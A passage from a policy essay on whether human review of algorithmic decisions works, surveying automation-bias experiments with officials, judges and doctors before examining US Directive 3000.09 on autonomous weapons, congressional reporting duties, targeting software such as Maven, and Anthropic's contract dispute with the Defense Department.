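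Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system easier to adopt, because the agency can praise the software's accuracy and, when critics point to its errors, reply that a person decides. The Austrian employment service called its jobseeker algorithm objective and precise, but also only a "second opinion". After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

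Several of the experiments Green relied on tested members of the public, and almost all predate language models. Later studies of professionals and newer systems have complicated his conclusion but not overturned it.

### Civil servants, recruiters and bankers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

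The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They too deferred to the algorithm no more than to a human expert, and this time the ethnic pattern did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected the reason was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Officials had just spent months reading about it and were probably on their guard. The experiments tested for automation bias by asking whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert, so someone who accepted bad advice from both would not count as biased.

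The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the experiment, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who had done well. They then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

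Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more money by always following the advice. The advice still influenced their decisions. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove bias based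 on nationality.

The professionals ignored advice that would have made them money and still absorbed some of its bias, and both are bad results for oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but in this experiment a plain warning about discrimination did not make participants more sceptical. In interviews, they said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, the task was artificial. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and could not telephone anyone, so they had little chance to use the judgement that recruiters say they contribute.

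### Judges who overrode a risk score

In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to estimate the effect of having an algorithm rank the defendants instead. The algorithm could have reduced crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

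That was a simulation, and real judges can disregard a score. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Megan Stevenson found that after Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, releases rose slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

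A 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have. Letting every judge override the algorithm would therefore help a few defendants and harm many more, while banning overrides would lose the benefit of those made by the better judges.

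A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges a score in some cases and withheld it in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2024 that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that both the score alone and a language model tested on the same cases would have done worse than the judges. The Dane County system was a simple points scale, while Kleinberg's team had trained a model on a very large set of records, which may explain part of the difference in results. A finding that an algorithm outperforms judges applies to the particular algorithm and court studied.

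This evidence also bears on the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed Wisconsin judges to consider a score if it did not determine the sentence. Green thinks this condition is circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions. The court's approach also depends on judges knowing how much a score influences them, but experiments with simulated cases suggest that they often don't.

### Experiments with newer AI advisers

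The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received sound advice. The trial was small, but its participants had much more preparation than most officials who use such tools will get.

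*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that when the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5% of the time. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, but a control group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer on the same questions.

Showing people more of a system's workings may not help them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Displays that showed separately what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants ignored disagreement between the two conclusions but took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although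 the researchers had designed the task so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Written explanations improved accuracy but also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Other groups followed wrong advice less often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These rates can't be compared directly with the tutors' rate, because the tasks differed and so did the way the researchers counted mistakes.

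At the Chinese company Alibaba, customer service staff received suggested replies from generative AI during real chats. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff took roughly six to eight seconds to decide whether to use a suggestion. They used 22.8% of the suggestions that fitted the customer's problem and 19.1% of those that did not, so they rejected most of the bad suggestions but barely distinguished them from the good ones.

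Reviewers who often reject a system's output can therefore seem careful when they are closer to indifferent. Regulators who treat frequent overrides as evidence of meaningful involvement would readily have concluded that the Alibaba staff were meaningfully involved.

### When a reviewer improves the result

A reviewer helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer notices 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct results. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases.

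| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

This reviewer improves the result only if the system is wrong in more than about 11% of cases. The reviewer is the same in every row, but adds more errors than they correct when the system is more accurate than that. An agency could change this balance by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. All the errors reviewers introduced would then be wrongful payments, which the agency may think less serious than wrongful refusals.

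In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Agencies usually buy software because they expect it to be better than their staff, and human review is less promising in that situation.

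The best-known case of reviewers doing well comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its child welfare office uses a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse, and for a time a technical fault gave staff wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Staff could spot implausible scores because they had the caller's account and the family's records. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues from a case study that ambiguous loan applications also require human judgement. In hiring, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), few tests have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

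### Four causes, and which of them a law can reach

Reviewers fail for different reasons, and some of these are easier to write into a statute than others.

| Cause | A rule that would address it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per case | Limit the files each reviewer handles in a day | Staffing records and system logs |
| Only disagreement attracts scrutiny | Audit a sample of agreements as well as overrides | Audit reports |
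| The reviewer sees only the system's account | Name the documents the reviewer must read | Whether the reviewer opened them |
| The recommendation comes first | Hide it until the reviewer has recorded a view | The software's design |

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI estimate. Bad advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. The sample was too small for firm conclusions. Soldiers choosing targets may have much less time than a pathologist, but a legislature could give reviewers in a benefits office more time by limiting caseloads and paying for the extra staff.

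However, giving reviewers more time does not ensure that they will use it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that pilots said they would not trust AI blindly, but also refused to check every recommendation it made. In related experiments, people relied more on wrong advice as they grew used to the system, even when they used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. A reviewer who passes a test in the first week may therefore no longer review well a year later.

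Accountability can encourage or discourage careful review. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flying a simulated aircraft made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, by contrast, gives referees a reason to agree with the software. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a referee who disagrees must revise the ruling, and the department will then investigate the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but a referee who signs a wrong ruling prompts no investigation. The department could remove much of this incentive by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

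The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers access to independent information, which helps explain the results of both the Allegheny staff and the best bail judges. A law can require this access fairly precisely. California's rule for health insurers names the medical history and the treating provider's recommendation, while its rule on dismissals lets a reviewer rely on the same data as the software. On this evidence, reviewers should catch more errors under the first rule. Neither rule can supply information that nobody collected, and an agency that replaces interviews with online forms may leave its reviewers with only the data the software has already processed.

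Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's can also reduce over-reliance, but it takes more effort and does not solve the problem. The pathologists all gave their own estimate first, yet in 560 assessments they moved it across a clinically important threshold 67 times to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A legislature could still require this order, and compliance would be easy to verify by checking whether the software hides its recommendation until the reviewer has answered. Agencies would resist because they would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. If a Nevada referee had to reach a conclusion before opening the draft, the tool would save only the time spent writing it up, and the promised reduction from three hours to five minutes would not happen.

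### Testing the reviewers before adopting the system

A statute can require an agency to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, even though it cannot make them attentive. Green proposes this requirement as part of what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion with only light supervision, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot.

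In cases between these, people and software could work together if the agency showed that the combination improves decisions. The agency would test the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then on the staff who would use it. It would submit its report to the public or an elected body for approval and keep monitoring after adoption. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that has required departments since 2018 to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure that already applies to regulations.

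In Nevada, the department could write 100 mock appeals, set the tool to recommend the wrong ruling in 20 of them, and have some referees decide the cases with the tool and others without it. If the referees with the tool signed 12 of the 20 wrong rulings, and those without it got only four of the same cases wrong, the department would know that a referee's signature was a weak safeguard before any claimant depended on it. It should also compare the other 80 cases, since the tool might prevent more mistakes there than it caused in the 20.

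Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act for the German research institute ZEW, similarly concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. In 2021, Green found no policy that required such a test before deployment.

The proposal has drawbacks. Referees who know they are being watched in a trial will probably be more careful than they are on a busy workday. A test also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, and a small agency might spend more on trials than on the software. Defenders of automation can also object that agencies don't have to prove that their existing officials decide well, so the requirement applies only to automation. That complaint is fair, but the mock appeals would answer it because they also measure how well referees decide without the system.

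### Is a human decision worth having?

If human review often fails, perhaps people should stop demanding it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found no convincing justification for such a right against the state. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, he wants people to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, likewise concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

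On accuracy, the experiments mostly support Huq. If software wrongly refuses 2% of hardship claims and officials wrongly refuse 5%, a right to an official's decision harms more claimants than it helps. But these averages don't show which claimants are wrongly refused. The officials' mistakes may be scattered, because one official is strict and another is tired, so a second official has some chance of correcting them. The software may make the same mistake about every carer with irregular night shifts, and repeat it each time they apply. Huq could reply that a well-calibrated system would not treat carers this way, but someone would have to think of testing it on carers to find out.

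Other arguments for human involvement do not depend on accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human judgement do not justify handing decisions to machines, because judging people involves emotional and moral considerations. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, alongside the absence of discrimination. A claimant can question an official at a hearing and complain to a superior, and a court can order the official to reconsider. These procedures make someone answerable to the claimant, even though they do not make the original decision more accurate.

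The accountability argument is strong, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes claim. An official who signs 60 rulings an hour is accountable only in the sense that there is a name to blame, which is what Green warned about. It would be better to hold the head of the agency accountable for buying the software and setting the caseload, and a law could do that without putting a reviewer on every file. The argument does support having a person with the power to change the result when somebody objects. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right would do little if the person hearing the objection just read the software's reasons and agreed with them. France already forbids authorities to rely exclusively on the algorithm when they decide an appeal, and a stricter rule would have the official reach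 a new decision before seeing the old one.

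## Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, so it does not limit how far an army may let software choose whom to attack. The main US rule on this is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must leave room for human judgment, and autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, need two rounds of approval from senior officials. But the directive does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. It allows a soldier to launch a drone that picks its own target an hour later, if the right officials have approved that kind of drone.

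### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the department intends to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the target they chose.

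Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has approved, so it is usually at level 5 or below on the ten-level scale of automation. A supervised autonomous weapon is closer to level 6, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

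Autonomous weapons in this sense are not new. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s and would arguably meet the definition. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator.

The same drone can count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, a US defence company, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the military uses the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon although it could use it as an autonomous one. The department's rules partly address this. A weapon with both modes needs the senior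 approvals, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that would require approval without getting it. But a drone counts as semi-autonomous if the department doesn't *intend* it to select targets in any mode, even if its software could. Moving it into the autonomous category might take only a changed setting and a new order.

### What the standard requires

The directive's central sentence requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The design only has to *allow* that judgment. Article 14 of the AI Act works in much the same way, requiring developers to make oversight possible without obliging anyone to use it in a particular case.

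The department has never defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb may have days.

The judgment can also come before the weapon is released. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy armour is there and releases an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the tank it hits.

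Other provisions are easier to test. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. An engineer can check, for example, whether a drone keeps searching for targets after its two-hour window has closed. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. The military services must test the weapon against an enemy trying to fool it and certify that operators are trained to use it. The people who authorise or operate it must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but there is no similar check for what counts as "appropriate".

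Directive 3000.09 does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which journalists and politicians often attach to it. The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Two senior reviews

Most of the directive's force comes from its approval procedure. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The table summarises the main things they must verify.

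| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators will need | Tests, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
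| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in use or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered enemy countermeasures, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Only Defense Department officials take part in the review. But they have different jobs and each can block the weapon, so the review is a more demanding check than one clerk's signature on a benefits decision.

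Formal development typically starts after engineers have completed a preliminary design. Horowitz confirmed that the policy does not cover earlier science and technology work, so a team can build and demonstrate a prototype before the officials see it. The broad definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises but includes any prototype that the military uses operationally, so a commander cannot use an unapproved autonomous drone in battle by calling it an experiment.

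A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved, even if they differ little from those of the previous version. Suppose the officials approve a drone for attacking radar stations in a desert, and the service then updates it ten times, adding a new type of radar, then a coastal area, and so on until it attacks vehicles near towns. Each update may be small, but the tenth version clearly falls outside the original approval. Few civilian rules on automated decisions have a similar requirement.

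It depends on honest reporting, though. The service that owns the drone is the first to judge whether the differences are substantial. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on that, but only when asked.

### Exempt weapons and the waiver

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews and go through ordinary procurement instead:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
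- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment, such as incoming missiles or drones, so a sentry gun that selected people would need both reviews. The exemptions exist because an attack can move faster than an operator can approve shots. If 60 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 12 shots, and the other 48 drones would get through.

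Supervision at that speed is still a weak safeguard. In 2003, Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British and an American plane over Iraq, killing three airmen. The crews could stop the system but had only seconds to judge whether it was wrong.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Separate rules cover mines, which go off without anyone choosing the victim. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons has mattered much more than the exclusion of mines.

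In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the officials who conduct them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the review procedure, so a weapon that skipped both reviews must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and its operators must still obey the law of war. But the senior officials do not check whether these requirements are met.

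### A drone swarm and a scattered tank formation

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may search for them.

At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a specific target group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks," the glossary's example. The glossary explicitly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, although Just Security says the examples only suggest that broad categories would not qualify. The swarm may therefore attack only the tanks in the selected formation.

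A tank driving at 15 kilometres an hour could be five kilometres away after 20 minutes, so a search certain to cover the whole formation would take in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. That circle may contain other tanks, and the difficulty is telling them apart from the formation's. What the swarm is allowed to do depends on how each drone finds its target.

| How the drone finds a tank | Category | Senior reviews |
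|---|---|---|
| It has tracked that tank since the operator selected the formation | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| It sends a picture to the operator, who selects the tank | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| It attacks any tank of the right model in the search area | Autonomous | Needed, unless waived |
| It matches the tank to one in the earlier pictures | Unclear | Arguable |

The last row is the hard case. If the matching is right nine times in ten, a swarm that attacks ten tanks will on average hit one that nobody selected. A lawyer for the brigade could say that the department *intended* the drones to engage only the original formation, which is all the definition requires. A critic could answer that once the tanks split up, the software was choosing individual vehicles, and that this is what selecting a target means.

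Enemy tanks are usually lawful targets whichever formation they belong to, so attacking the wrong ones may not matter under the law of war. It does matter if a tank's crew is surrendering or if allied troops have captured the tank. The best guide here is the requirement to finish within the intended time and area. If the commander intended to attack a column on a road, the swarm should stop or call the operator when it finds the road empty. If jamming blocks the radio link, it can only stop. A brigade that wanted its drones to keep hunting could ask for approval of an autonomous weapon with a fixed search area and time limit. Officials would then at least have to consider beforehand that the formation might scatter.

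Just Security adds that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones carried out an unlawful attack after the tanks dispersed.

### A policy the department can rewrite

The directive binds everyone in the department, but it is not a statute. The Deputy Secretary approved the current version, and a successor could replace it without a congressional vote or public comment. Horowitz attributed the 2023 revision mainly to a bureaucratic requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. People outside the department cannot readily sue over a breach. A court-martial could in theory consider one, but a foreign civilian whose house was destroyed by a drone would have to rely on other law.

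Congress has responded by requiring information through the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill. Basumallik and colleagues trace three such requirements.

| Defence act | What the department must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons | Briefing within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved or deployed, including under a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
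| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Written notice within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though it can carry a classified annex. Congress can't use any of these duties to block a change or a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues note that if the department tells the committees a waiver will last six months and then lets it run for three years, section 1061 doesn't clearly require a second notice. They suggest requiring one.

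The reports may still matter because much about these weapons is otherwise hidden. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no direct denial that the country had done so.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that.

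NSPM-11 does not specify what the update should change, including whether the department should keep the standard of appropriate human judgment. The update must ensure that AI adoption is deliberate and respects the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon could meet that definition, and so might one that someone checks only after the attack.

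Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and allies. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), he also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the department had studied the risk that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn those countries against American bases. He asked for answers by 26 June.

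The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not released. If it changed the directive, the 2024 defence act entitles the defence committees to a briefing, which need not be public.

The department has been reorganising itself around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November that aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate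 available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not provide it. If the department can work around a missing statute this way, its own directive is not a strong barrier.

### The defence act for 2027

Both chambers have drafted provisions on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence act, and Basumallik and colleagues compare them as they stood in July. The House text would give the department a year to update its policy, including the directive. The updated policy would have to preserve human command responsibility for the use of force and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends it. These requirements also cover "artificial intelligence-enabled systems", so they could apply to planning and targeting software that the present directive leaves out.

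The Senate text is more detailed. It would put a policy on autonomous weapons into statute, and it uses the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment in several places. It does not address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the department could keep granting waivers.

Putting the standard into a statute would stop the Deputy Secretary from deleting it, but wouldn't define "appropriate". The department would still interpret the word, probably without judicial review. The House's demand for named commanders is easier to verify, although a name on a form is weak evidence of human judgment, as it is in a benefits office. Basumallik and colleagues would consider a statute that expires after a year or two, so that Congress had to look again as the technology changed. An expiry date would also let opponents end the rule simply by doing nothing.

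By 17 November the bill had stalled, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee had approved its own by 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate had failed. Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise, which Senator Tim Kaine expected to be settled at the same time as the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse, and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections, will start again.

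### Software that recommends targets

The directive regulates weapon systems, so it does not require senior review of a program that recommends targets. Suppose that software scans satellite images and intercepted calls and lists 200 buildings as military targets, with coordinates and a ranking. An officer approves 150 of them, and aircraft drop guided bombs on those. The bombs are semi-autonomous because a person selected each building, so they need no senior review, even though software chose the candidates.

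The US military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an Army corps that used Maven and hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The corps's targeting staff of about 20 was doing work comparable to that of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people did make 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. Those decisions include rejections, and software may save time on routine steps, but 72 seconds is not long to check, for example, whether a warehouse is now being used as a shelter.

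The Washington Post reported that in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were cutting work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He was probably right that people made the final decisions, but the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume that they could have caught a bad recommendation, particularly if they saw only the evidence that the software selected.

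Just Security expects autonomy to move further from the weapon itself. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out steps throughout an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear how the directive's categories would apply to such a system.

Other rules do apply to targeting software. The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to verify a target, with or without software. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, as Basumallik and colleagues explain, also requires the department to create a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to all "major" systems by January 2028. A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool for 300 specialists might therefore fall outside the January 2028 deadline, although its mistakes could be far worse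 than those of an AI office assistant with 50,000 users. A committee set up under section 1535 must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including safeguards that keep people making decisions where appropriate.

The civilian memorandum M-25-21 excludes national security systems. NSPM-11 required a separate governance policy for those systems within 90 days, and that policy was to follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

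### The dispute with Anthropic

With so little law in place, a commercial contract became one of the main limits on military AI. Anthropic, whose models the department used on classified networks, did not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, arguing that its models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors.

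The department could cite Directive 3000.09 to show that the government already had rules on autonomy and did not need a supplier's. But Anthropic could cite it to show that those rules allow fully autonomous weapons once officials approve them, so "any lawful purpose" would have included the use the company objected to.

Anthropic sued, and the early rulings split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding it likely that officials were retaliating against the company for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The courts were considering what a government may do to a company that refuses its demands, and neither ruling decided whether a supplier's view of autonomous weapons should bind the military.

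OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute. It published a clause barring the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause is weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding condition because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also said the agreement held the department to the policies in force at the time. If that is right, the 2023 directive could still apply under the contract even after the department had replaced it everywhere else.

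NSPM-11 then made the department's position general policy. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

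Part of this is hard to dispute, since no army would accept a radio that its manufacturer could switch off during a battle. The ban on unapproved changes also resembles the French requirement that public bodies validate each new version of an algorithm. But the same clause stops a supplier from enforcing any limit on how the military uses its model. One can think that Anthropic, which has no democratic mandate, was the wrong body to set the limit and still want someone other than the user to set it, most obviously Congress.

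### Nuclear launch

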